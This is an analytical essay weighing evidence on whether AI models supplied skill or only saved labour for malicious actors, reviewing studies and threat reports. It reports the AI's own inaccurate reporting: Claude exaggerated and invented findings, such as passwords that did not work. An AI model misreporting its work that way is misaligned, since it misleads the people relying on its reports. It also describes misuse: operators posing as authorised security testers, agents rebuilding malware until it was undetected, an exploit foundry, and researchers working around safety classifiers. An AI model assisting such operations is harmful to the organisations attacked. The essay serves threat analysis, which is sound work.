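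Everyone first took a test of security skills. Those who failed could not take part, and the rest were sorted by score into an "expert" or an "open" division. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers then recorded keystrokes, command histories, network traffic, security alerts, hourly questionnaires and the participants' own notes on their reasoning. No AI company has such a complete view of its users, so traces of skill should have a good chance of appearing in these experiments.

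The experts did get further into the network (p = 0.0424). The researchers measured this by ranking its segments from 1, at the entrance, to 12, at the deepest targets. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiment 2*, a summary of the second round, also reports that more skilled people made more progress. But most participants never got past rank 2, including people who had passed a demanding selection, so an attacker who stalls early may still be fairly skilled. An AI model could also help an attacker get further, so progress would be a poor guide to the skill of someone who had one.

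The choice of methods revealed less about skill. *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) analysed 33 of the participants. A language model sorted their activity, taken from security alerts, into 11 standard categories of attack technique, which produced 1,964 recorded uses. Membership of the expert or open division did not significantly predict technique use (p = 0.584), but psychological test scores did. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines inside the network 2.3 times as often, relative to how often they scouted for information. Kim and colleagues suggest that, among skilled attackers, habits of thought may shape the choice of technique more than training does.

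The statistics don't fully support this conclusion. The model estimated the effects of the psychological tests on each technique separately, but for expertise it estimated only whether experts used more or fewer techniques overall, so it could have missed experts favouring different techniques. Scouting also made up 71% of the recorded uses, which left little data on rarer techniques. Most importantly, the study compared skilled people with more skilled people. Its results are a reason not to rank two capable attackers by the kinds of technique they used, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a log could separate Ana from Ben. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists related exercises that included undergraduates as well as experts, which might offer a wider range of skill.

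GAMBiT also shows how differently analysts can interpret the response to failure. Beltz and colleagues built a model that estimates which biases an attacker is prone to. When attackers drop a technique that has just failed, the model raises its estimate of their tendency to overreact to recent results. When they keep using a technique that repeatedly fails, it raises its estimate of their tendency to ignore unwelcome evidence. The researchers also designed a finer measure that treats repeating a command unchanged as a sign of unreflective work and methodical adjustment as a sign of reflection. They did not turn it into finished software, but it matches the most useful check on retries, which is whether anything relevant changed between them.

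The network can also make an attacker's log look less skilled. In some rounds, the researchers planted decoys, such as fake administrator accounts. Participants aimed 68% of their commands at machines on the route to the target in the second round, which had no decoys, but only 50% in the third, which had them. Both groups came from the same recruitment drive and had passed the same test, so an inefficient log may reflect a confusing network more than a lack of skill.

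### What coding transcripts reveal about understanding

GAMBiT recorded commands, not conversations with a model. The most useful evidence about conversations comes from a randomised trial done at Anthropic. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o that was able to write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and it scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz.

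The researchers then watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for code and pasted it in | 4 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had the AI find or check errors again and again | 4 | 24% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% |
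| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% |

These groups are far too small for precise comparisons, and the programmers chose how to work, so their working patterns may reflect differences between them as much as they affected the scores. Still, the results support looking at who diagnoses the errors. The programmers who repeatedly left diagnosis to the AI understood least and were also the slowest. Those who asked only about concepts ran into many errors, but they solved them alone and did much better.

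Requests for code were less informative. Shen and Tamkin note that the people who scored 86% worked in nearly the same way as those who scored 39%. Both groups had the AI write the code, and the main difference was that the higher scorers asked a few follow-up questions. An investigator whose log ended after the code appeared could not have told the groups apart. If the higher scorers had put their questions to a different chatbot, they would have looked in the first company's log as if they had only delegated the work.

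The quiz measured what people had learned about Trio in about half an hour, not how well they could program. All the participants had used Python for more than a year, and more than half had coded for at least seven years. Even so, 21 of the 25 AI users with usable recordings asked for explanations, including introductions to basic ideas. Experienced programmers normally ask elementary questions about an unfamiliar tool.

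In the group without AI, 22 of the 26 programmers finished both tasks within the 35-minute limit. Because the groups were assigned at random, roughly four of the 26 people with AI would probably have failed to finish without it. Twelve of the 26 people with AI used it in one of the three low-scoring ways. Treating those patterns as signs of dependence would therefore probably be wrong for most of the 12, at least for this task and time limit. The numbers are small, but they illustrate how a person can rely heavily on a model and understand little of what it produced, yet still have been able to do the job alone.

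Changes in a transcript over time don't always reflect changes in the operator's skill. The programmers who handed over more and more of the work began by asking questions and ended by delegating everything. Someone who saw only the end of their transcripts would probably have rated them lower than someone who saw only the beginning, though they had lost no skill.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) studied traces of practice left by 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, but looked for the pattern it would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick debugging retries. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Among recent entrants who reached the finals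 of a university contest that bans AI, a shift towards the same pattern was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.055).

Yao thinks many of the ordinary users let AI replace their practice, while the contest's qualifying rounds had selected people who used it to practise better. If so, a smooth record with few retries is a mildly bad sign of skill among ordinary users and a mildly good one among those who qualified. A likelihood ratio estimated from students or hobbyists may therefore be wrong for criminals, and one estimated from criminals a company caught may be wrong for those it missed.

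### When an agent does the work

The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had to write questions, move code into an editor and decide what to do about errors. Coding agents remove many of these steps and can try a fix before the operator has typed anything. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from such tools because they no longer have to think through their questions. Investigators also have fewer of the operator's own words to judge when an agent does this work.

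An agent that repairs most of its own mistakes can greatly reduce the likelihood ratio. In the invented example, 80% of dependent operators and 40% of competent ones reported errors without a diagnosis, a ratio of 2. With such an agent, perhaps 98% of dependent operators and 95% of competent ones never diagnose anything. The ratio falls to 1.03, so the lack of a diagnosis is almost no evidence of dependence. A correct diagnosis is still evidence of competence, with a ratio of 5 to 2, but very few operators give one.

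Retries similarly reveal little about the operator's skill when an agent makes them. An agent's log may contain hundreds of failed commands and corrections but only five sentences from a person. In that case, the retries mainly show how the agent handles failure. Before drawing any conclusion about the operator, investigators have to separate what the person typed from what the agent generated and what other programs sent automatically.

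The operator's remaining traces are the opening instructions, any standing rules they wrote, the results they accepted or rejected, and their interruptions. Ana might tell the agent to work on copies of ten photos first, and stop it when it opens the wrong folder. Opening instructions are the easiest of these to borrow, since they can come from a template or another chatbot. An interruption that responds to what the agent did seconds earlier is much harder to prepare in advance. But better agents make fewer mistakes for anyone to catch, and if the agent gets the photos right without help, Ana's log looks just like Ben's.

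## Do the cases of apparently unskilled offenders show that AI supplied the skill?

Anthropic made its strongest claims about unskilled offenders in August 2025. They concerned a ransomware seller in the United Kingdom, whom the company calls GTG-5004, and North Korean workers who hold remote programming jobs under false identities. In both cases, Anthropic concluded that Claude was doing skilled work that these people could not do themselves.

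Anthropic published no real prompts, as Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) pointed out, so outsiders have to rely on its descriptions. Those descriptions vary in confidence between the full report and a shorter post about it, although Anthropic released both at the same time.

| Where the statement appears | Ransomware seller | North Korean workers |
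| --- | --- | --- |
| Full report, case summary | "apparent dependency on AI" | "apparent dependency on AI" |
| Full report, key findings | "seemingly complete dependency" | "complete dependency" |
| Full report, implications | "cannot independently implement basic encryption" | "cannot independently write basic code" |
| Shorter post | "could not implement or troubleshoot core malware components" | "cannot otherwise write basic code" |

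The case summaries give an impression that investigators formed from logs. Entries further down the table state the same impression as a fact about what people can do, although the shorter post keeps one "appears" for the seller. Anthropic cites no additional evidence for the firmer wording, so the hedged versions are the ones worth testing.

### Three malware developers

GTG-5004 was advertising ransomware on criminal forums by January 2025. The basic program cost $400, a full kit with a console for managing victims cost $800, and a separate tool for disguising malicious programs cost $1,200. Anthropic analysed the ransomware and judged it capable. As the seller kept giving Claude directions, the company also saw the product develop in stages, from basic encryption to features that hinder analysis and recovery, and then to a system for delivering and controlling the malware. Anthropic is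 well placed to report these points because it has the logs.

The claim that the seller could not have done this alone is an inference. The best argument for it is that the product combined several specialities, including encryption and the inner workings of Windows, and that the seller appeared to leave the troubleshooting to Claude. Someone who understood the code would probably have diagnosed at least a few faults themselves over a long project. If the log contains no example of this, it is much better evidence of dependence than one short conversation would be.

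The main rival explanation is that the seller could program reasonably well and delegated the work to save time. The seller had some abilities, since they knew which features to ask for, ran a hidden website, made demonstration videos and advertised on several forums. Anthropic describes no occasion when the seller tried to fix something without Claude and failed, which would be the most direct evidence of inability. It also doesn't describe the seller's earlier work or use of other models.

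Buying a kit may have been another alternative to using AI. If other criminals sold kits like those on the price list at similar prices, anyone with $800 could have had working ransomware without writing any code or prompts. In that case, AI let the seller make a product instead of buying one, which matters more for the seller's profits than for the number of people able to attack. Anthropic doesn't report how many buyers or victims there were, so it isn't clear that the product led to any additional attacks.

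The published evidence still supports the conclusion that Claude did much of the technical work on ransomware that somebody offered for sale, and that the seller probably understood less of it than the product suggested. The seller may well have had nothing to sell without AI, but the evidence doesn't establish this.

A Russian-speaking developer in the same report also used Claude to write malware that evades security software. Anthropic labeled both cases "no-code malware", but said this developer had strong knowledge of Windows internals and understood assembly, a programming language close to the processor's own instructions. The developer still "relied heavily on Claude for implementation".

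The developer and the ransomware seller both delegated similar work to Claude and refined the results with its help, but Anthropic judged that only the developer understood the work. Heavy reliance on Claude can't explain why the judgements differed. The developer presumably wrote something that revealed knowledge, such as a precise technical requirement or an informed correction, but the report doesn't describe the evidence for either judgement. Without it, readers can't tell whether the ransomware seller showed ignorance or just never had a reason to show knowledge.

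The shorter case descriptions seem to contain copying mistakes, so a single phrase in them about an offender's abilities is weak evidence of skill. The sentence about how methodically the Russian-speaking developer refined the malware appears word for word in the case of a criminal who used Claude to profile victims from stolen browser data, where its reference to evasion techniques makes little sense. A list of methods from a case about a stolen-card shop also reappears in full in a case about fake identities.

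For the Russian-speaking developer, the best argument for uplift is speed. Samples of the malware appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks uploaded files with many antivirus programs, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, which Anthropic takes as a sign of possible active use, though the developer may also have uploaded some of them to see whether antivirus programs would catch them. In either case, the two hours measure how quickly the finished code left the developer's computer, not how long the developer would have needed to write it alone. The evidence supports only the claim that a knowledgeable person had Claude do the coding and probably saved time.

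A few months earlier, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a novice malware developer with "limited formal coding skills" who was building tools for remote access and for exposing people's private information. One toolkit began with basic functions and grew to include facial recognition and dark web searches. A tool for building malware started as a simple script generator and later gained a full graphical interface.

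This before-and-after record is the best evidence for uplift in the case, because it compares a person with their own earlier work. But Anthropic thinks the novice probably got the original toolkit off the shelf. If so, their own ability at that time could have been higher or lower than the toolkit suggests. The later features are also hard to assess, because Anthropic calls the malware builder's output "undetectable" but did not confirm that anybody had used it. The word may describe what the novice was aiming for better than what they achieved.

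Anthropic also leaves open whether the novice learned anything. In March it wrote that AI could flatten the learning curve for criminals, which implies that they end up more skilled. In August it wrote that criminals were outsourcing technical competence instead of acquiring it. If the company had closed the account on the last day, a novice who had learned could have carried on, but one who had outsourced everything would have been left with tools they could not repair.

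Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reported that the novice made tools they couldn't have made without the AI model. Anthropic had written only that the tools were beyond the novice's actual skill level, which leaves open whether a forum or a bought kit would have helped as much. The case supports a narrower claim than either, that somebody with little formal training had much more elaborate tools after working with Claude. Nobody outside Anthropic has shown how well the tools worked.

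### Could the North Korean workers write code?

The North Korean case may be more informative than a case involving a single criminal because it involves many people. Anthropic found the accounts through public reporting on the scheme and information from other companies, so it did not select the workers for appearing incompetent. However, workers who managed without Claude would be missing.

Front-end development (building the parts of a website or app that users see) made up 61% of the workers' activity on Claude. General programming made up 26%, interview preparation 10% and work on servers 3%. Anthropic considered about 80% of the usage consistent with holding a job. A skilled front-end developer who delegated a lot of work to Claude could produce the same percentages, so they don't show that the workers lacked skill.

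The most direct evidence of the workers' skill is a set of example prompts that Anthropic's investigators wrote to illustrate what they had seen. In one, a worker asks "how to check go installed?", referring to the programming language Go. In others, workers ask how to use Outlook, how to set up Kafka (software for handling streams of data) on Kubernetes (software for managing many servers), and what a line containing a database address means. In examples unrelated to programming, one worker asks what an emoticon means, and another is puzzled by a colleague's message about the first picnic of the season. While building a false identity, a worker asks which country the University of Technology Sydney is in.

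These questions point to different gaps in knowledge. The questions about the picnic and the emoticon suggest unfamiliarity with English and office small talk. Many good front-end developers have never set up Kafka or used Go, and most of the experienced programmers given AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial asked similarly basic questions about an unfamiliar library. The request to explain the code of "my settings page" raises the most doubt about a front-end developer's skill, but programmers often take over code that somebody else wrote.

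The prompts are simulated, so they convey the investigators' impression but don't show how common such questions were. Anthropic mentions "a large number of accounts" but doesn't say how many of the people using them asked for elementary help. If only a fifth of the workers struggled with basic code, every example could be faithful to real prompts and the statement about the group would still be wrong.

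Anthropic's claim that the workers could not build even basic front-end components without step-by-step guidance is a stronger argument than its examples. Most of their work was front-end, so unfamiliarity with the tools is a less convincing explanation here. Getting hired doesn't prove that they could program, because they also used Claude for help during coding assessments. If the logs show the same workers asking for the same elementary guidance month after month, that would be good evidence that they lacked the skill their jobs required.

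The best rival explanation comes partly from Anthropic's own account, in which North Korea used to select workers young and train them for years at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University and Kim Chaek University of Technology. The scheme began before language models came into use, so trained workers had been getting and keeping such jobs without AI. Anthropic argues that AI has now removed the limit that training placed on the number of workers. That would explain the logs only if at least some of the workers in them had skipped the training, and Anthropic doesn't say when they were recruited or what they had studied.

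In *Far from home*, Kim and Reddy (2026) draw on former workers' experiences and describe the overseas jobs as a prospect for young North Koreans with technical skills. This fits the older picture, though these former workers may have left before AI changed recruitment.

Trained workers could also write prompts that make them look untrained. Anthropic believes that each worker can probably now hold several jobs at once. Someone working three jobs in a second language would give AI routine work they could do themselves, and would ask it about the unfamiliar tools each new employer uses. On this explanation, AI has greatly increased how much work each person can do, which would still earn the regime more money, but it hasn't replaced their training.

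Microsoft, which tracks some of the workers as Jasper Sleet, describes them similarly. According to its *AI as tradecraft* (2026), they use AI much as many ordinary employees do, to translate messages, draft replies and answer technical questions. It helps them meet expectations "even in unfamiliar domains", which suggests that they already know some domains. But Microsoft doesn't report having tested their programming either, and its description is consistent with some workers being as weak as Anthropic believes.

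By October 2026 Microsoft had placed Jasper Sleet at the top of a four-stage scale of AI adoption, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). The top stage means that a group uses AI throughout its work. Excellent programmers could reach it as easily as beginners, so the ranking is strong evidence that Jasper Sleet uses AI heavily but almost no evidence that it needs AI to do the work.

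The logs support the claim that North Korean workers relied heavily on Claude, for both English and code, to get and keep jobs, and that some seemed to lack knowledge their colleagues would take for granted. It is plausible that AI also lets North Korea send weaker programmers abroad. But the claim that the workers cannot write basic code goes beyond the published evidence. Anthropic banned their accounts but did not report whether any of them lost their jobs or switched to another model.

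### An attacker who failed against harder targets

Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, used a very different kind of record to rate one attacker's own skill as low to medium. Its report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a campaign against FortiGate devices, which are firewalls that control access to an organisation's network. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 of them in over 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices open to the internet, without exploiting any flaws in the FortiGate software.

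The attacker left files on a publicly accessible server, where AWS found AI-written attack plans, victims' data, source code and the attacker's own documentation. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* reports that an independent researcher examined more than 1,400 files from what appears to be the same campaign. The files included saved prompts and results in folders named after Claude, and evidence that the attacker used the Chinese model DeepSeek. The investigators could therefore see work involving more than one company's models and what happened when the attacker acted on the results, while a single provider often sees neither.

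AWS bases much of its estimate of the attacker's skill on failed attacks. The attacker's notes record that targets had installed security updates, closed the connections the attack needed or run software versions it did not affect. These failures alone are weak evidence of low skill, because an expert would also have failed to exploit a flaw that wasn't there. AWS found stronger evidence in how the attacker responded to failure. The attacker could not work out why an attack had failed, adapt the code or find an unusual way around the problem. AWS also found that the models' instructions were technically accurate, but that the attacker struggled whenever conditions differed from the plan.

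The attacker usually responded by moving on to an easier target. AWS takes this as a sign of limited skill, but a skilled criminal with many targets might not have spent long on a difficult one either, and CyberInsider reports that one of the attacker's automated runs covered 2,516 targets in 106 countries. The inability to diagnose failures is better evidence of limited skill than the decision to move on, because an attacker who asks for help with a particular network and still can't make progress has tried to break into it.

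The same failures limit how much skill AI could have supplied. The attacker used at least two companies' models and turned to the second for help when stuck inside a victim's network. The attacker once gave a model the complete layout of the network, with working passwords, and asked for a plan to get into systems the attacker had not yet been able to reach. If the models of early 2026 could have fully made up for this attacker's missing skill, the difference should have been most visible on well-defended networks. Instead, the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward attacks.

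In some cases the attacker did get beyond the initial break-in. AWS confirmed that the attacker stole complete password databases from the systems that manage accounts across an organisation's network. The attacker mostly used well-known, freely available tools for this stage, so it is hard to say how much of the skill came from the models and how much from the people who wrote the tools.

The best argument for uplift in this case is scale. AWS found so many custom programs, in several programming languages, that it would normally have suspected a well-funded development team. The code had typical signs of AI authorship, including comments that only repeated function names, and it failed in unusual situations. Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* that AI makes certain attacks more accessible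 to less sophisticated people and lets them do more.

Ready-made software is the strongest alternative explanation for the apparent skill. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found that a server AWS had linked to the attacker was running CyberStrikeAI, a free platform that combines more than 100 security tools and coordinates them with AI. Some of the apparent skill may therefore have come from the platform's developer. AI is still part of the explanation, because the platform is built around it, but a chatbot and an unskilled user did not produce everything by themselves. Trying common passwords on large numbers of devices is also easy to automate, and AWS says the attacker could automate routine tasks. AWS doesn't estimate how many of the 600 devices the attacker would have reached without AI.

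Amazon is not completely disinterested, since it backs Anthropic and AWS does not name the companies whose models the attacker used. However, CyberInsider reports that the independent researcher's investigation found the same technical limits. The FortiGate case therefore supports the claim that AI probably helped an attacker of modest skill break into many poorly protected organisations at once, but did not make that attacker able to breach well-protected ones.

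## What did AI add for skilled and organised actors?

Under the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", Anthropic argues in its September 2026 report that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state hackers and individuals. Its examples are a lone political hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator. Each attacked many victims, and Anthropic thinks attacks on that scale would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

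An attack can require fewer people while still requiring the same level of skill. The heading is true only if some of the attackers lacked skill before they used the model, but what Anthropic knows of their backgrounds mostly suggests they were already skilled.

### One extortionist against 17 organisations

In an early case, Anthropic reported that a criminal it calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to attack at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data, threatened to publish it and demanded at least $75,000, and occasionally more than $500,000. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access points for weaknesses, helped during live break-ins, disguised malware and read stolen financial records to work out what each victim could pay. Anthropic concluded that one operator with AI can have the impact of an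 entire criminal team.

The best evidence of what the criminal already knew is the file of standing instructions for Claude Code. Anthropic's simulated version lists several ways of stealing passwords, a seven-step routine for each new network and more advanced methods for use inside it. If the criminal wrote the file from memory, they had probably broken into networks before, but they may have copied it from a forum or had another model write it. Anthropic doesn't say where it came from. Anthropic also calls the file a guide to the criminal's preferences and says Claude still decided how to get into networks and which data to take.

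If the criminal did write the file, Claude mainly added scale. Without it, even an experienced extortionist working alone would struggle to search the records of 17 organisations and write a tailored ransom note for each in a month. The same person might still have attacked five victims, or all 17 with cruder notes and a hired accomplice. Anthropic gives no figure for what such criminals achieved before AI. In its case summary, it says only that the attacks would be "more difficult and time-consuming" for one person to do manually, which is a weaker claim than saying one person can now do the work of a team. It also doesn't report whether any victim paid.

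### How autonomous was GTG-1002?

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a better-organised operation, which it attributed to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and a handful of the break-ins succeeded. The operators built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude, and they told the model it was doing authorised security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people made four to six critical decisions per campaign.

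Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the percentage. If it counted commands, routine scanning would make up much of the total, and the figure would be weak evidence of who did the difficult parts. Humans made only a few decisions, including whether to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. People with years of experience may make those decisions much better than beginners, even if each takes only a few minutes.

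Claude also made mistakes that people had to catch. It exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An operator can detect a false password by trying it, but recognising that a supposed secret is already public takes some knowledge of the target. These errors therefore gave skilled operators an advantage over unskilled ones using the same framework.

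Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders look for the same attacker. Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Critics also pointed out that the group had relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools, as Anthropic itself had reported.

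The missing indicators are a serious gap because outsiders could not confirm the break-ins or the degree of autonomy without them. Their absence is not evidence that Anthropic was wrong, though, and its September 2026 report lists indicators for several operations. Tentler's objection is much weaker now that Google has also found attackers using autonomous systems. The point about ordinary tools still holds, but it weakens only the claim that the attacks were technically new, because a model that runs familiar tools against 30 organisations can still save a great deal of labour.

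When a state-sponsored group's attack shows a high degree of AI autonomy, this is better evidence that the group saved labour than that it lacked skill, particularly if it built the framework itself. According to Anthropic, by September 2026 publicly available frameworks such as PentAGI offered many of the same capabilities. An investigator who found a similar framework in a new case could therefore no longer assume that its user had the skill to build one.

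### The attackers behind Anthropic's claim

The espionage operator in Anthropic's September report, GTG-20006, is the weakest support for its heading. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. In 2020, before language models could write much useful code, that group tampered with SolarWinds software updates and used them to get into nine US government agencies and about 100 companies. The group evidently did not need AI to run a sophisticated campaign against many victims.

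AI did change how skilled actors worked. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including government ministries and companies that make drone parts. AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. Previously, each detection forced attackers to spend time and money on new tools. People mostly refined the instructions for these workflows and chose the targets.

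Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them, "at least in theory". It doesn't report how long the group took to replace detected malware, either by hand or with agents, so the size of the gain is unknown. It also identifies one operator without saying how many others there were, so nobody can work out how many staff AI replaced. The case is good evidence that an already skilled group automated tedious work, but there is no sign that the group's skill had become unnecessary.

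GTG-10007 is a better test because two of its members were undergraduates. This Chinese-speaking espionage group, probably based in Changsha, targeted about 50 organisations. It also set up what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry, in which Claude searched software for unknown flaws around the clock and wrote and tested code to exploit them. Research on a major security product uncovered several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. A separate workflow found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in a month.

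On the STIX scale of attacker skill, attacking unknown weaknesses is expert-level work, so the two students who did it with AI may have gained depth as well as speed. But both were studying computing, and one had already done an internship in the security industry. They had far more experience than a typical beginner, though less than a veteran intelligence officer, and students with that background sometimes find unknown flaws without AI. We don't know how many the same two students found in a month before they had Claude, which is the comparison needed to judge what AI added.

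The undergraduates also worked in a team, which Anthropic describes as having shared tools and several parallel projects. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* attributes the foundry to "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic says only that two of the operators were students. More experienced members of the team may have designed the workflows. The team's hands-on work was also narrower than its automated work. Claude scouted foreign governments in several regions, while the operators focused their own break-in attempts on victims inside China.

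The lone political hacker, GTG-50029, comes closest to what Anthropic's heading describes. In spring 2026 the hacker, a French speaker, attacked European political parties, news media, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. With Claude's help, the hacker turned an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress into a working attack in a single session, and the attack succeeded against at least four sites. The hacker also built a search engine in which people linked to a political movement could be looked up by name, and filled it with tens of millions of stolen or leaked records.

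Few people could have built and run all of this alone before AI, so the case is strong evidence that AI added scale. The variety of the work, from finding a new flaw to building a large searchable database, suggests that it also added depth. Anthropic reports almost nothing about this hacker's earlier abilities, though it presents the case as an example of AI turning "low-level" political hackers into advanced, persistent attackers. "Low-level" is how security analysts have usually regarded politically motivated hackers, some of whom are professional programmers.

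The hacker's custom scanning program suggests that they may already have been able to program. It found the stolen access keys that the campaign ran on, so the hacker may have written it before having access to a good model. If so, they were not a beginner. However, the hacker could have obtained the first key another way or written the scanner with another company's model. The hacker also compared results from several models and used a public attack framework, so some of the apparent skill came from neither the hacker nor Claude.

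Anthropic's remaining example is a loose group of criminals it calls "advanced threat actors" and suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a collective already known for large data thefts. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours. In another, a criminal went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic thinks operators who work this way often don't understand the systems they break into.

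If that is right, AI has removed the need to be familiar with each victim's systems. The criminals may still have known how to find valuable targets and sell what they stole. The thefts were impressively fast, but Anthropic doesn't say how long comparable thefts took the same people before they used AI. Criminals who already had a valid token and ready-made scripts might have finished within a day without it.

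The published cases support the heading as a claim about labour, since they show that a few people can now run campaigns that used to occupy a team. To support it as a claim about skill, Anthropic would need an attacker who was clearly unskilled before using AI and then did something sophisticated. GTG-50029 may be that attacker, but the published evidence doesn't settle it. AWS documented the FortiGate attacker's modest skill much better, but that attacker had trouble with well-defended networks.

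Anthropic notes that people still chose the targets, decided how to make money from the results and reviewed what the agents had found. It also notes that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so greater autonomy did not reliably mean greater harm.

### Weapons engineers with their own hardware

Anthropic makes narrower claims about the groups that used Claude to develop weapons. It describes four cases, one in Yemen, one in Russia and two in China. Claude contributed software and documents, but Anthropic says the groups in all four cases already had expertise in the relevant weapons hardware and access to it.

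Anthropic says the rocket group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The natural baseline here is hired engineers, who may be hard to find in northern Yemen, so replacing them could matter even to people who know a lot about rockets.

It is unclear how much Claude's help mattered. The group's test firing apparently failed, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The failure is weak evidence against uplift, because experienced engineers also have failed tests and the group might have reached the test sooner with Claude than without it. But it does count against any claim that Claude supplied everything the group lacked. The group had also built an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude. If Claude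 helped build it, the group kept that benefit after the ban. If not, the toolkit is further evidence of the group's own ability.

The other three cases are mainly about speed and the amount of work completed:

- A user in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer, produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to defend ships against torpedoes. Claude also played a hostile reviewer, which shortened the usual rounds of human review.
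- A defence researcher in China went through 12 versions of a program for planning attacks on radar and air defences, and connected it to a model on the researcher's own network.
- A small freelance team in Russia with ties to a university tested software for a drone swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

Anthropic rated the maturity of the Russian team's systems, which is more useful for judging uplift than the sophistication of the plans. For the air-defence program, it counted how often the user mentioned particular weapons, but warned that these counts reflect the user's interests and not "the capabilities they achieved". Ambitious goals call for the same caution. The Yemen group wanted a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but that does not show that Claude brought the group close to building one.

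The documents are a more convincing example of saved labour than the guidance software, because a 200-page proposal is finished once it is written, while the software still has to work in flight. But the proposal's value depends on whether a buyer accepts it, and Anthropic doesn't report that any buyer did.

### An influenza researcher and "clerical" help

The influenza researcher also had plenty of expertise. They worked at an institution Anthropic considered credible, in a group that probably had physical access to virus samples. Over several weeks, Claude helped with the scientific literature, planning the study, analysing data and interpreting results, and edited the write-up. Anthropic judged the uplift to be "primarily clerical".

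Anthropic calls the help clerical, which fits editing well but fits study design and generating ideas less well, since scientists usually regard these as central to research. The judgement may still be correct, because a model can offer ideas that an expert has already had or improves before using, which makes the exchange look more important than it was. Judging whether this happened requires knowing what the researcher would have planned without Claude, and Anthropic doesn't describe any earlier plans.

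The researcher also got much less help from the older models than Anthropic's stronger models could have provided, according to the company. Its safety classifiers had kept this work off the stronger models, so the comparison is evidence that the safeguards limited the help. It doesn't measure how much the older models added over working without AI. An expert might gain little from the older models and a lot from the stronger ones. The low estimate therefore applies only to this researcher and these models, and gives no reason to expect that experts in general gain little from AI.

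The orthopoxvirus grant application shows how much more a newer model will write. Claude Opus 5 drafted its central hypothesis, experimental design, statistics and contingency plans in about an hour for one of the reseller's customers. That is remarkably fast, but the customer's expertise is unknown, and a trained virologist could have written such an application given more time. Anthropic says its biology cases are evidence that state-linked researchers want access to its models and work to get around its controls, not evidence of imminent biological threats to which Claude has contributed.

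### Why other companies reached different conclusions

In October 2025, two months after Anthropic described GTG-2002, OpenAI reported that it had found "no evidence of new tactics" among the hacking groups it had disrupted, and no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that every case showed "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities", according to WPTV's *Evolution not revolution*.

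Much of the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic comes from two meanings of "new". OpenAI was looking for capabilities that attackers in general had not had before, while Anthropic's claims are about what a particular kind of attacker can do. Someone who uses AI to carry out a ten-year-old attack for the first time has gained a new ability, even though the technique is old. Anthropic agrees with OpenAI about techniques, since it says none of the operations in its September 2026 report relied on an entirely novel one. GTG-10007 and GTG-50029 found new flaws, but the flaws were of familiar kinds.

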